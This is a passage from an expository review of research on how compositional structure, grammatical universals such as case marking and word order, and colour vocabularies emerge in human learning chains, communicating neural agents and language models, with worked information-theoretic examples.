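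Testing a frozen sender measures how learnable its code is but cannot change the code. In 2019, Fushan Li and Michael Bowling instead let the sender keep learning while they replaced the receiver with an untrained one at regular intervals, which created pressure for a code that is easy to learn. Accuracy drops after each replacement, and the sender begins to earn rewards again as the new receiver learns the code. Messages that fit a pattern start to succeed sooner, so training strengthens the sender's tendency to use them. A permanent receiver creates no such pressure to change a code that already works.

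In 2020, Yi Ren and colleagues replaced both the sender and receiver networks in every generation. Each new sender briefly learned from the previous sender's messages, with too little training to memorise them all. It then played the game with a new receiver, and rewards for success adjusted both networks. Finally, the sender labelled a set of objects to train the next sender. The short training is a bottleneck and the game keeps the code from becoming degenerate, so the design combines the same two pressures as the human chains that included communication. Galke and Raviv conclude that periodic resetting is the most reliable known way to get compositional codes from communicating agents.

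Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, worked out mathematically why brief training has this effect. They studied networks simple enough for exact equations, in which each layer only multiplies and adds. A language is then a sum of patterns with different strengths. A pattern that holds for many objects, such as a symbol that all red things share, is strong, and a name that belongs to one object is weak. Suppose a network with one hidden layer learns a pattern of strength *s* from its predecessor. If the inputs are suitably scaled, the strength when training stops is

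*s′* = *s* / [1 + (*s*/*s*₀ − 1) × e^(−2*st*/τ)]

where *s*₀ is the tiny strength before training, *t* is the training time and τ sets the speed of learning. Because *s* appears in the exponent, strong patterns are learned faster. With *s*₀ = 0.001 and 2*t*/τ = 20, a pattern of strength 1 and one of strength 0.3 develop as follows.

| Generation | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | 1 | 0.3 |
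| 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.002 |

Each generation learns the weak pattern less completely, so the next learns it even more slowly. A network without a hidden layer cannot separate the patterns this way, because it learns strong and weak ones at the same rate. If it keeps 90% of each pattern per generation, only 35% of each remains after ten generations. Jarvis and colleagues also prove that stopping a single generation early is not guaranteed to remove only the unwanted patterns, so repeated turnover of generations is necessary.

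Their networks cannot create structure, so any regularity must already be in the original language, and transmission across generations only determines whether it lasts. Each learner also sees every meaning, but for too short a time, whereas people in the 2008 chains never saw half of the words. The theory therefore explains how learners preserve a regular pattern better than it explains where the pattern came from.

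### Language models with a short memory

The version of GPT-3.5 in the matched comparison dates from 2022, and most of the work on communicating agents used small recurrent networks. Results from before 2025 are a poor guide to what current models can do. In a newer experiment, language models can see only a small part of what has happened, which makes their problem closer to the one people face.

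In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026), two models from different providers played a signalling game with their weights unchanged. The sender saw an object, a four-letter string, and sent a message of twelve symbols, each one of two kinds. The receiver chose among eight candidates, and both models learned only whether the choice was right. Each model could see its last 19 rounds, and a separate program rewrote its instructions based on its results.

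There were 4,096 objects and the same number of possible messages, so 19 rounds were far too few to build up a list of unrelated labels. But the models could use a compositional code with three symbols for each letter, so that a single correct guess could reveal the symbols for up to four letters. The models developed such codes and used them successfully for objects that had never come up in play. Successful pairs could still communicate when the researchers removed the record of past rounds, because the rewritten instructions contained the code in plain text.

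A second game had 216 objects of three letters each, and messages of eight binary symbols. There were six possible letters, so encoding each letter separately would take three symbols per letter, or nine in total, which is one too many. A systematic code is still possible if the sender treats the object as a number in base six. If the letters stand for 2, 4 and 5, the object is 2 × 36 + 4 × 6 + 5 = 101, and the message is 101 in binary. The models at first did little better than chance. Anand and colleagues then penalised the sender for using one message for several objects, kept successful rounds in the receiver's view and optimised the sender's instructions first. After these changes, only some runs succeeded.

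The second code follows a rule as strict as the first, but a receiver has to decode the whole message before it can identify any letter. The mixed language in Kharitonov and Baroni's experiment poses a similar difficulty. The two games also differed in the number of candidates, 20 instead of eight, so the comparison is imperfect. The researchers did not teach the finished codes to new models, which would have tested learnability directly.

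### Memorising without structure

Networks can learn codes with little structure when their memory is less limited. In Galke and colleagues' experiment, the networks' words for familiar scenes reached a similarity of at least 0.8 by round 60 in every language, even the least structured. Networks with larger hidden layers reached this level sooner. GPT-3.5 could do even better without finding any pattern, because it could copy the right word for each familiar scene from its prompt.

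Agents can even need more possible messages than there are objects. Chaabouni and colleagues found that their agents could not learn any working code, compositional or not, when the two numbers were equal. In the games with enough objects for generalisation, the smallest workable number of possible messages was on average about six times the number of objects. An equal number would be enough for a perfectly compositional code, and some theories hold that such a tight limit encourages compositional structure.

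People can memorise unstructured words, as the pairs who stayed together in the 2015 experiment did with 12 random labels, but after nine exposures to 23 words people still got a third of the answers wrong. Structure helped people, the small networks and GPT-3.5. For a network with ample capacity and practice, structure mainly affects how soon it learns the old words and what it does with new meanings. Such a network can learn a language that has almost no patterns.

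## Do grammatical universals come from learning or from use?

The languages in these experiments differed in how much structure they had. Human languages also resemble one another in what kind of structure they have. Linguists call a pattern that recurs across unrelated languages a universal, although most universals are strong tendencies with exceptions. A grammar could become common because learners acquire it more easily, or because speakers reshape their language when they need to be understood. To separate the two explanations, experimenters can teach learners a grammar and check whether they change it before anyone has to communicate with it. They can also train a language model on text, with no listener involved, and measure which grammars are harder for it to learn.

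### Word order or case marking

A listener has to work out who did what to whom. English shows this through word order, so *the dog bit the man* and *the man bit the dog* mean different things. Other languages use case marking, an ending or small word that shows a noun's role. Languages with flexible word order, such as Russian, Tamil and Turkish, tend to have rich case systems, while languages with fixed order, such as English and Chinese, have little or no case marking.

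*Emergence of linguistic universals in neural agents via artificial language learning* (Lian, 2025) uses a toy language with four ways of saying that Tom chases Jerry. The verb always comes last, and the marker *mk* may follow the object.

| Sentence | Order | Possible meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Jerry chase | subject first | Tom chases Jerry, or Jerry chases Tom |
| Tom Jerry *mk* chase | subject first | Tom chases Jerry |
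| Jerry Tom chase | object first | Tom chases Jerry, or Jerry chases Tom |
| Jerry *mk* Tom chase | object first | Tom chases Jerry |

Suppose speakers use both orders equally often and add the marker two thirds of the time. A sentence then averages 3.67 words. One sentence in three has no marker and leaves the listener with two equally likely meanings, or one bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is 0.33 bits. In a fixed-order version, which has only the first two sentences, the order always identifies the subject, so the marker adds length without removing any uncertainty.

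Speakers of the flexible version can remove the ambiguity in several ways.

| Strategy | Mean length (words) | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting language | 3.67 | 0.33 |
| Keep both orders, always use the marker | 4 | 0 |
| Keep both orders, mark only object-first sentences | 3.5 | 0 |
| Use one order, never use the marker | 3 | 0 |

### People who only had to learn

In 2017, Maryia Fedzechkina, Elissa Newport and Florian Jaeger taught languages of this kind to two groups of 20 people. Participants watched short videos, such as one of a chef hugging a referee, and heard a description of each. One group learned the fixed-order version and the other the flexible one, both with optional markers.

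After three days, both groups still used the word orders in the proportions they had been taught. The fixed-order group used the marker less and less, and 14 of its 20 members ended up with shorter sentences. The flexible-order group used the marker significantly more than the fixed-order group, especially in object-first sentences. The two groups had therefore recreated the trade-off between fixed word order and marking found across the world's languages.

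Participants never had to make a partner understand them, so Fedzechkina and colleagues concluded that learners themselves balance effort against clarity. But adults have spent their lives making themselves understood and may bring those habits to a learning task. Kanwal and colleagues suspected this of their own participants.

### Networks that learn first and communicate later

Newly trained networks have no such habits. Researchers had already put them in iterated learning chains but found no clear trade-off. In 2023, Yuchen Lian, Arianna Bisazza and Tessa Verhoef therefore added communication, in a framework called NeLLCom (Neural-agent Language Learning and Communication).

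NeLLCom agents start with the toy grammar rather than inventing a code, so the researchers can see how learning, and then communication, affects it. Ten characters and eight actions give 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible meanings, and the researchers kept a third for testing.

In the learning stage, the speaker network learns to turn a meaning, such as (chase, Tom, Jerry), into a sentence that the grammar allows. The listener network learns to recover the meaning from the sentence. The grammar produces a new sentence for each meaning on every pass through the data, so the networks cannot memorise which meanings have a marker.

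In the communication stage, the speaker describes a meaning to the listener, and both receive a reward that increases with the probability the listener gives to the right action, subject and object. They no longer have to follow the original grammar. Sentences can have up to ten words, and the reward does not depend on length.

| | Fixed-order language | Flexible-order language |
|---|---|---|
| Original grammar | always subject first, marker in 67% of sentences | half subject first, half object first, marker in 67% |
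| After learning | same order, marker slightly above 67% | same proportions |
| After communication | same order, marker use falls steadily | object first about twice as common as subject first, marker in about 55% |

These are averages over 20 pairs for each language. Learning alone left the languages almost unchanged, because the networks reproduced each variant as often as they had encountered it. After communication, 17 of the 20 pairs with the fixed-order language used shorter sentences. Most pairs with the flexible-order language came to prefer one order and dropped the marker mainly from subject-first sentences, much as people had.

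Understanding of new meanings in the flexible language rose from 38.7% to 61.5%. The ambiguity of unmarked sentences, which Lian gives as the reason for the low starting figure, can't be the whole reason, because a listener who understood every marked sentence would have been right at least 67% of the time. The networks must also have had trouble with combinations that were not in their training data.

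The pairs found very different solutions. One almost always put the object first and added the marker, which left 0.08 bits of uncertainty but took 3.91 words per sentence. Another dropped most of its markers without settling on an order, which took only 3.19 words but left 0.77 bits. Only one pair clearly improved on both measures. It put the subject first 76% of the time and used its markers mostly in the other sentences, averaging 3.43 words and 0.09 bits. Several human participants had done this.

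The networks faced no penalty for length, so it is unclear why they dropped markers at all. Lian suggests that they make a language more systematic whenever this does not harm understanding. But using the marker every time would have been just as systematic, so the networks may just tend to drop optional words. They dropped fewer markers in the language that needed them, which is better evidence that communication played a role. Most pairs stopped communicating successfully near the end of training, which Lian attributes to the instability of REINFORCE, the training method. The results therefore depend partly on when the researchers measured them.

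### Marking only the unexpected

Many languages with case marking use it selectively. In Spanish, "Pepe sees the film" is *Pepe ve la película*, but "Pepe sees the actress" is *Pepe ve a la actriz*, with an extra *a* before the phrase for the person. Linguists call this differential case marking. People usually act and things are usually acted upon, so a human object is less expected and gets a marker.

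One explanation is that speakers add a marker where a listener might otherwise misunderstand. Another is that people find it natural to match an unusual situation with a longer or more complex form, even when nobody would be confused. In 2012, Fedzechkina, Jaeger and Newport found that learners began to mark unusual subjects and objects more often after four days of training without a partner. Kenny Smith and Jennifer Culbertson later pointed out that in the language used in that study, each noun for a person appeared only as a subject or only as an object, so listeners could tell which it was without a marker. They repeated the study with more than 300 people and did not find the effect after learning alone, but it appeared when participants used the language with a simple chatbot.

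*Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2025) tested the same idea on neural networks, which have no concept of a person. Half of the 20 characters and things in the networks' world could be either the subject or the object of a sentence, and the other half could appear in only one of these roles. The networks could learn which was which only from how often each one appeared in each role. The researchers ran 50 pairs of networks for each of three languages.

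Learning alone again left the proportions unchanged. After communication, the networks used fewer markers overall but were more likely to keep them in sentences where either noun could have been the subject. The odds of a marker, converted from the researchers' statistical model, were 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0 times as high in these sentences as in the others, depending on the language. Lian and colleagues conclude that communication is needed for this pattern to emerge, as Smith and Culbertson had found with people.

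However, people in Smith and Culbertson's study added markers during communication, while the networks dropped them and relied more on word order. When the researchers started with markers in only half of the sentences, the networks tended to drop all of them, so the final experiments started at 60% or 67%. The effect therefore depends on starting with enough markers for the networks to drop them selectively.

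### A learner with no listener

In *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*, Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) asked which marking systems are easier to learn, rather than whether learners change them. They inserted markers into English film and television subtitles according to 18 rules. One rule put a marker after every object that was a person or animal, as in "The doctor helped the boy P", and the reverse rule marked only inanimate objects. They then trained a separate model from random weights on each version of the subtitles, using GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

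For each rule, the researchers tested the models on 1,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they had a marker. The table shows how often the models gave the correct sentence the higher probability, averaged over the 12 rules that depended on a single noun.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Marks unusual subjects or objects, as human languages do | 85% |
| Marks usual ones | 68% |
| Applies to objects | 79% |
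| Applies to subjects | 74% |

The models therefore learned the human-like direction of marking better, without a listener or any reward for being understood. This is compatible with the results from communicating agents. Lian and colleagues showed that networks do not create selective marking by learning alone, while Deng and colleagues showed that selective marking is easier to learn if it marks unusual cases. Learning could help preserve a pattern that communication had created.

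The two kinds of rule also differ in how often they apply. Rules that mark unusual cases put a marker in 7% to 31% of the relevant clauses, while rules that mark usual cases put one in 69% to 93%. Across all 18 rules, those that affected more sentences were harder to learn (correlation −0.56). Among the six best-learned rules the correlation was weak (−0.17), so Deng and colleagues think frequency is only part of the explanation. They also note that English already marks less usual forms, such as plurals, and that they trained only one model per rule.

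Human languages overwhelmingly mark objects rather than subjects, but the models had only a five-point advantage for objects. Deng and colleagues suggest that this universal comes from conversation, where the subject is usually what people are already talking about, so an object in that role needs to be marked. A model trained to predict the next word has little exposure to this pressure.

### Impossible, implausible and unattested languages

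Some linguists argue that people are born with a language-specific bias towards certain grammars, which Noam Chomsky calls universal grammar. Others think that general learning abilities, such as a preference for simple patterns, are enough to explain grammatical universals. Language models offer a test because they use the Transformer, a network design that wasn't built around grammar and also works well on images and protein sequences. Researchers alter the text of a real language, train a model on the altered text and check whether it is harder to learn than the original. They use three kinds of altered language, which are easy to confuse.

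| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | No child could acquire it as a native language | A marker always comes exactly four words after the verb |
| Implausible | It goes against a strong tendency, but people can learn it | English with *the house in* instead of *in the house* |
| Unattested | Nobody has found a language like it, for whatever reason | *books three the interesting* for "the three interesting books" |

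An unattested language may be impossible, or it may be absent by historical accident. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) reserve "impossible" for languages that violate a bias specific to language. They consider some other unattested languages absurd, such as an English in which every sentence is repeated four times.

If implausible languages are harder for a Transformer to learn, general learning abilities may be enough to explain why they are rare. If it learns impossible languages as easily as real ones, something else must constrain human language, perhaps an innate grammar, limited memory or the demands of conversation.

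### Are impossible languages harder for GPT-2?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, quote a 2023 essay in which Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that models like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". The essay relied on experiments with older recurrent networks, which Mitchell and Bowers had published in 2020.

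Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), they trained GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words, some reversed them, and some placed a marker a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned English better than the most heavily altered versions, and Kallini and colleagues took this as evidence that the models' biases match what is possible in human languages.

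Bowers and Mitchell reply that several impossible versions were almost as easy as English, and that the hardest were random or more complicated. One of the hardest used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so the model had to learn many languages at once. Hunter (2025) argues in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* that the most important comparison is confounded. A constituent is a group of words that works as a unit, such as *the old house*, and human grammars depend on such groups rather than on counting. In the counting test, the control language puts the marker right after the verb and the impossible one puts it four words later. A model can learn either rule without recognising constituents, so the impossible language may be harder only because its gap is longer.

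Perplexity, the usual measure in these studies, can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to human grammar. Some rules, such as reversing every sentence, give each sentence its own unique altered version. Each altered sentence is then as likely as its original, so a perfect predictor would predict both languages equally well. Any difference in a model's perplexity between the two languages therefore comes from how hard each language is for that model to learn.

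A random shuffle breaks this rule, because one sentence can have many altered versions. A sentence of ten different words has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so shuffling it adds up to 21.8 bits of surprise, or 2.2 bits per word. Training cannot remove this extra uncertainty. An alteration that turns several natural orders into one makes the language more predictable than the original.

### Implausible word orders

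Languages that put the verb before the object, like English, usually have prepositions (*in the house*), while languages that put the verb after the object, like Japanese, usually put the equivalent word after the noun. Experiments have found that children and adults learn languages with consistent orders more easily, including adults whose own language is inconsistent.

Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, changed one such pairing at a time, five in English and five in Japanese. They trained two types of model on 100 million words of each version. At the end of training, perplexity was significantly worse than for the real language in only one of the ten cases. Over the whole of training, the models learned all five altered versions of English more slowly than real English, but they learned none of the altered versions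 of Japanese more slowly than real Japanese.

The researchers then gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in the altered order, and checked whether it preferred the order of its own language. All the models did much better than chance, but models of the real languages were more accurate in all ten cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that a bias specific to language is not necessary for a preference for consistent word order. Their alterations relied on automatic parsing, and when they checked the swaps by hand, between 55% and 96% were correct, depending on the alteration. Errors make a text less regular, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some or all of the difference in accuracy.

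Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, studied this question in 12 languages from four families, using translations of the same sentences. They trained GPT-2 on about 10 million words of each language and on shuffled and reversed versions. Every language except Italian had lower perplexity than all its altered versions. In Italian, swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference to perplexity.

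The advantage disappears when the languages are pooled. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for the models than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. A simple classifier trained to tell real languages from impossible ones by their perplexity scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect. A model's difficulty with a language is therefore a poor guide to whether people could speak it.

Yang and colleagues also rearranged noun phrases in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese. Of the 24 possible orders of determiner, number, adjective and noun, some are common, some are rare and some are unattested. Perplexity did not separate the attested orders from the unattested ones. All five altered versions had lower perplexity than the real languages, although the difference was significant only in English. This is probably because real languages allow exceptions, such as *a beautiful five days*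 in English, while each altered version always used one order. English also became more predictable when its usual order was strictly enforced.

A generalisation test gave a different answer. The researchers showed each model the original and the altered version of a sentence and counted how often it preferred the version that matched its training:

difference = score of the model trained on the real language − score of the model trained on the altered one

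The difference was positive in all four languages for both unattested orders, so models were less reliable on these orders than on natural ones. But in English and Chinese it was also positive for every attested order, including the one each language normally uses. Some of the effect must therefore come from the alteration itself rather than from the rarity of the order.

### Opposite results from the same model

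Ziv and colleagues trained GPT-2 on nine languages and on six impossible versions of each. The real language was easier for the model in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance (*p* = 0.892). Swapping neighbouring words made the language harder for eight of the nine languages, but reversing whole sentences did so for only two. Difficulty also varied more between languages than between a language and its altered versions. Ziv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 lacks the biases that make the altered languages impossible for people.

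This contradicts Yang and colleagues, who found that reversed sentences were harder for their models in all 12 languages. The two groups used the same model design but different texts, training schedules and ways of dividing text into tokens. Ziv and colleagues treated whole words as units, while Yang and colleagues used tokens that can be parts of words, so shuffling could break words apart. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) avoids this by shuffling whole words in ten European languages, and still finds that less regular orders are harder to predict. Broken words are therefore unlikely to explain all the difficulty with shuffled languages.

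Ziv and colleagues argue that a real bias should not depend on such technical choices, but their own negative result depends on them too, which counts against their conclusion. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) found that presenting shorter, simpler sentences first substantially changed which languages a model seemed to prefer. Network design also matters. In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025), common word orders helped models handle sentences longer than those in training, and recurrent networks matched the world's languages better than Transformers did. A recurrent network has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, so this result supports the idea that limited working memory, rather than an innate grammar, makes some orders common.

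### Larger models

These studies used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with models of up to 14 billion weights. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for altered English than for the matching natural version.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (117 million weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
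| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Order reversed from a random point onwards | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| A fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| A new random shuffle each time | 84% | 92% | 39% |

The gap nearly disappeared for the counting and reversal rules, but for random shuffles it grew from 34% to 39% between the smallest and largest Qwen models. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the loss of meaning, but even a perfect learner would show the same result because random order adds uncertainty.

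Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to size, but training probably matters at least as much. The larger models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before the researchers trained them further on altered English, so they only had to learn the alteration, much as an English speaker might learn a word game. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, had a gap of 22% on the fixed shuffles, smaller than the 37% of a Llama model six times its size. The result supports Chomsky's claim that language models can learn impossible languages, but does not show how easily a large model would learn one from scratch.

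### Small preferences over many generations

In all the altered-language studies, researchers trained a model once and compared scores. Real languages pass through many learners, and Ziv and colleagues note that small differences in difficulty could grow over generations. Griffiths and Kalish's two-language example showed how the effect of a slight preference can grow in this way when learners always choose the most probable language.

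The five-point advantage for marking objects might therefore be enough to produce a near-universal, even though Deng and colleagues considered it too weak. Models also learn implausible word orders more slowly, which could have a similar effect even if they eventually master those orders.

The NeLLCom networks, however, reproduced the proportions in their training data. Learners who do this pass on a mixture of forms largely unchanged, which probably explains why chains of copying networks preserved redundant markers. Communication changed the proportions by rewarding some forms more than others. An experiment could test both explanations by passing a NeLLCom pair's language through generations of new networks, with and without the communication stage. If selective marking became general only in the chains with communication, use would be creating the universal. If it also spread without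 communication in chains that started with a little selective marking, a learning bias would be enough to complete the change.

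## Do people, agents and language models divide up colours in the same way?

The experiments on word order and case marking used a fixed set of characters and actions. Colours, by contrast, shade into one another, and speakers of different languages divide them in different places. English has eleven basic colour words. In languages with only three, one word usually covers light colours, another dark colours and the third reddish colours, as Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) explain in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*.

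Researchers have tested colour naming in people, communicating agents and language models by the same standard, the Information Bottleneck. It rates a vocabulary by how much a listener learns from its words and how many distinctions its speakers have to make.

### The Information Bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the Information Bottleneck in 1999 as a general method for compressing information. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) applied it to colour words by treating naming as a signalling game. The speaker sees a colour, forms a slightly blurred idea of it, *M*, which mixes in similar colours, and says a word, *W*. From the word, the listener infers which colour, *U*, the speaker probably had in mind.

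The complexity of a vocabulary is the information its words carry about the speaker's ideas, in bits:

*I*(*M*;*W*) = Σ *p*(*m*) *q*(*w*|*m*) log₂ [*q*(*w*|*m*) / *q*(*w*)]

Here *p*(*m*) is how often the speaker has the idea *m*, *q*(*w*|*m*) is how often the speaker says the word *w* when they have that idea, and *q*(*w*) is how often they say *w* overall. If speakers always use the same word for the same colour, complexity is the average surprise of hearing a word, so it is 1 bit for two equally common words and 2 bits for four.

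Accuracy, *I*(*W*;*U*), is the number of bits by which a word reduces the listener's uncertainty about the colour. The best vocabulary is the one with the lowest value of

*I*(*M*;*W*) − β × *I*(*W*;*U*)

where β (beta) sets how much extra complexity a bit of accuracy is worth.

Suppose red, pink, black and navy are the only colours and come up equally often. A speaker who sees red or pink assigns 90% probability to that colour and 10% to the other. Black and navy are harder to tell apart, so for them the split is 75% to 25%. Before hearing a word, the listener has four equally likely colours to choose from, which is 2 bits of uncertainty.

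With one word for red and pink and another for black and navy, the listener is left with two equally likely colours, or 1 bit of uncertainty out of the initial 2. Accuracy is therefore 1 bit. Complexity is also 1 bit. Giving pink its own word raises complexity to 1.5 bits, because the three words are now used a half, a quarter and a quarter of the time. Hearing the word for red or the word for pink leaves the listener with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and hearing the shared word for black and navy leaves 1 bit. The average is 0.73 bits, so accuracy rises to 1.27 bits.

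| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | Objective at β = 1.5 | Objective at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words: red and pink; black and navy | 1 | 1 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| Two words: red and black; pink and navy | 1 | 0.36 | 0.46 | −0.08 |
| Three words: red; pink; black and navy | 1.5 | 1.27 | −0.40 | −2.30 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.36 | −0.04 | −2.08 |

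When β is below 1, one word for everything is best. Of these vocabularies, the first two-word vocabulary is best at β = 1.5 and the three-word one is best at β = 3. Separate words for black and navy become worthwhile only when β exceeds 5.3, because people can hardly tell these colours apart. The other two-word vocabulary is never best, because it groups colours that look different.

The full method also lets speakers use two words for the same colour in varying proportions, which is sometimes better than any strict division. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) gives this as a reason why inconsistent naming within a language may be efficient.

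Accuracy corresponds to communicative success, except that it gives credit for near misses. It also assumes an ideal listener who knows exactly how the speaker uses each word. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) points out that it is not always realistic to assume this, or to assume that words always arrive without errors. Complexity stands in for how hard a vocabulary is to learn and remember, since finer distinctions give a learner more to remember, but it does not measure how quickly anyone learns. Neither quantity depends on word length, so production effort plays no part in this standard.

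### How close are human languages to the optimum?

The main source of data on human colour naming is the World Color Survey, which grew out of work by Brent Berlin and Paul Kay. Researchers showed people 330 coloured chips one at a time and asked them to name each colour. The chips cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from white to black. The survey covers 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers each, according to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*.

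Zaslavsky and colleagues compared these languages and American English with the best possible vocabularies. They represented each chip by its position in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. For each language, they found the β at which it came closest to the optimum. The average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under a rival theory in which complexity is the number of common colour words. The languages' categories also resembled the optimal ones, with an average distance of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.47 for the rival theory.

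These results depend on how often people need to talk about each colour, which nobody recorded. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated it from the naming data, which makes the argument partly circular. They reduced the problem by testing each language with an estimate based on other languages.

As β increases, the optimal vocabulary gains categories one after another, roughly in the order that Berlin and Kay proposed for human languages in 1969. Differences in β therefore account for much of the variation between languages. Languages with three colour words are the clearest exception, because their categories differ from the optimal three.

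Efficiency alone is also a weak test of whether a vocabulary is human-like, so experiments have to check for resemblance to real languages too. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial vocabularies by choosing random central colours and mostly giving each chip the name of a nearby centre. These vocabularies tended to be more efficient than the human ones, but 38% looked unlike any language in the survey.

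### Chains of people

In a 2013 study, Xu and colleagues tested whether learning alone would lead people to human-like colour categories, so participants did not have to make a partner understand the words. The researchers ran 30 chains of 13 participants, and 20 of the chains started from random labels. The maximum number of invented words ranged from two to six across chains. Each participant saw six labelled examples of each word, which stayed on the screen while they labelled all 330 colour chips. The researchers drew the next participant's examples from these answers.

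The labels, random at first, soon came to name compact regions of colour. From the fourth generation onwards, the distance between the chains' vocabularies and the surveyed languages did not differ significantly from the average distance among those languages. In the three-word chains, the categories were dark, light and red (*The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World*).

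Any regular division of the chips might look more human-like than random labels, so the researchers shifted each final vocabulary along the range of hues. This kept its regularity but moved its boundaries, and the match with real languages became significantly worse. All the participants spoke English, which could also have influenced the categories. Nine other people named the chips with six English colour words, and their answers resembled one another much more than the chains' vocabularies resembled those answers. This rules out simple copying of English but not a subtler influence.

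These chains kept most of their distinctions, while the unfiltered chains of 2008 lost most of their words. Much of the difference is probably due to the procedure, because participants in 2008 typed words from memory, whereas the colour participants chose from a short list with the examples in view.

Vocabularies can become more informative even when nobody needs to be understood. Carlsson and colleagues describe an explanation that Jon Carr and colleagues proposed in 2020, in which learners prefer simple categories and informativeness sometimes improves as a side effect. In the four-colour example, a learner who expects similar colours to share a name will tend to stop grouping red with black and pink with navy, and instead group red with pink and black with navy. This raises accuracy from 0.36 to 1 bit, even if the learner never thinks about a listener.

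### Networks that learn, communicate or do both

Carlsson and colleagues tested the two pressures separately in small neural networks, using the method of Yi Ren and colleagues in which new networks replace old ones. A speaker network received a chip's CIELAB coordinates and produced a word, and a listener network chose one of the 330 chips. The reward depended on how close the choice was:

reward = e^(−0.001 × *d*²)

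where *d* is the distance between the two colours. An exact answer earns 1, a chip 10 units away earns 0.90 and one 50 units away earns 0.08. After the game, the speaker named 300 randomly drawn colours to train the next speaker. The chains started with random names and ran for up to 250 generations, with between three and ten words available or, in one set, 100.

| Pressures | Resulting vocabularies |
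|---|---|
| New learners and communication | Efficient, and as complex as human languages |
| New learners only | Fairly efficient, but often too simple; about 6% had one word for all colours |
| Communication only | Informative, but often more complex than any surveyed language |

With both pressures, the vocabularies also resembled human languages more than the 800 artificial ones did. Carlsson and colleagues then started chains from the 302 artificial vocabularies that were efficient but looked unlike any real language. The average distance to the most similar real language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and efficiency improved slightly. Most of the chains with three words ended near the human three-word pattern rather than the theoretical optimum. The researchers suggest that the human pattern may be easier to reach by gradual change.

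The same study casts doubt on the simpler explanation that learning alone shapes colour categories. Human colour categories are mostly convex, meaning that any colour between two members of a category also belongs to it. Convex categories are easy for networks to learn, and some researchers argue that this is why languages have them. Carlsson and colleagues built vocabularies that divided the chips into vertical strips by hue, ignoring lightness. The strips were highly convex, and a network learned them at least as well as human vocabularies, but they were less efficient than human vocabularies and did not resemble them.

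The evidence that communication alone produces overly complex vocabularies is weaker. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a discrimination game without adding new generations of learners, and the vocabularies had a human-like range of complexity. This result depended on the networks sending separate symbols rather than continuous signals. The difference from Carlsson's result may come from the game, since a broad word is often enough to pick the target from a few candidates, while Carlsson's listener had to choose among all 330 chips. Some of the networks' categories still differed from human ones.

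Communication can also move networks away from a human vocabulary they have already learned. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2026), networks first learned English colour names and then played a communication game in pairs, with two distractors. Accuracy rose from 87% to 94%, but the convexity of the colour categories fell from 0.60 to 0.24, compared with 0.32 for people. A word could end up covering scattered patches of colour, which did not matter as long as the one partner network could interpret it.

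Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, trained pairs of networks to communicate about objects in photographs rather than colours. The speaker named one of two objects in a photograph, and the listener had to pick it out. Training rewarded some mixture of success at this task and two general aims, which were to convey an accurate idea of the object regardless of the other one and to keep complexity low. The researchers trained 270 pairs with different mixtures and compared their vocabularies with the names English speakers had given the objects.

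| What training rewarded | Right object picked | Difference from English in number of words | Distance from English categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right object only | 95% | 559 | 0.84 |
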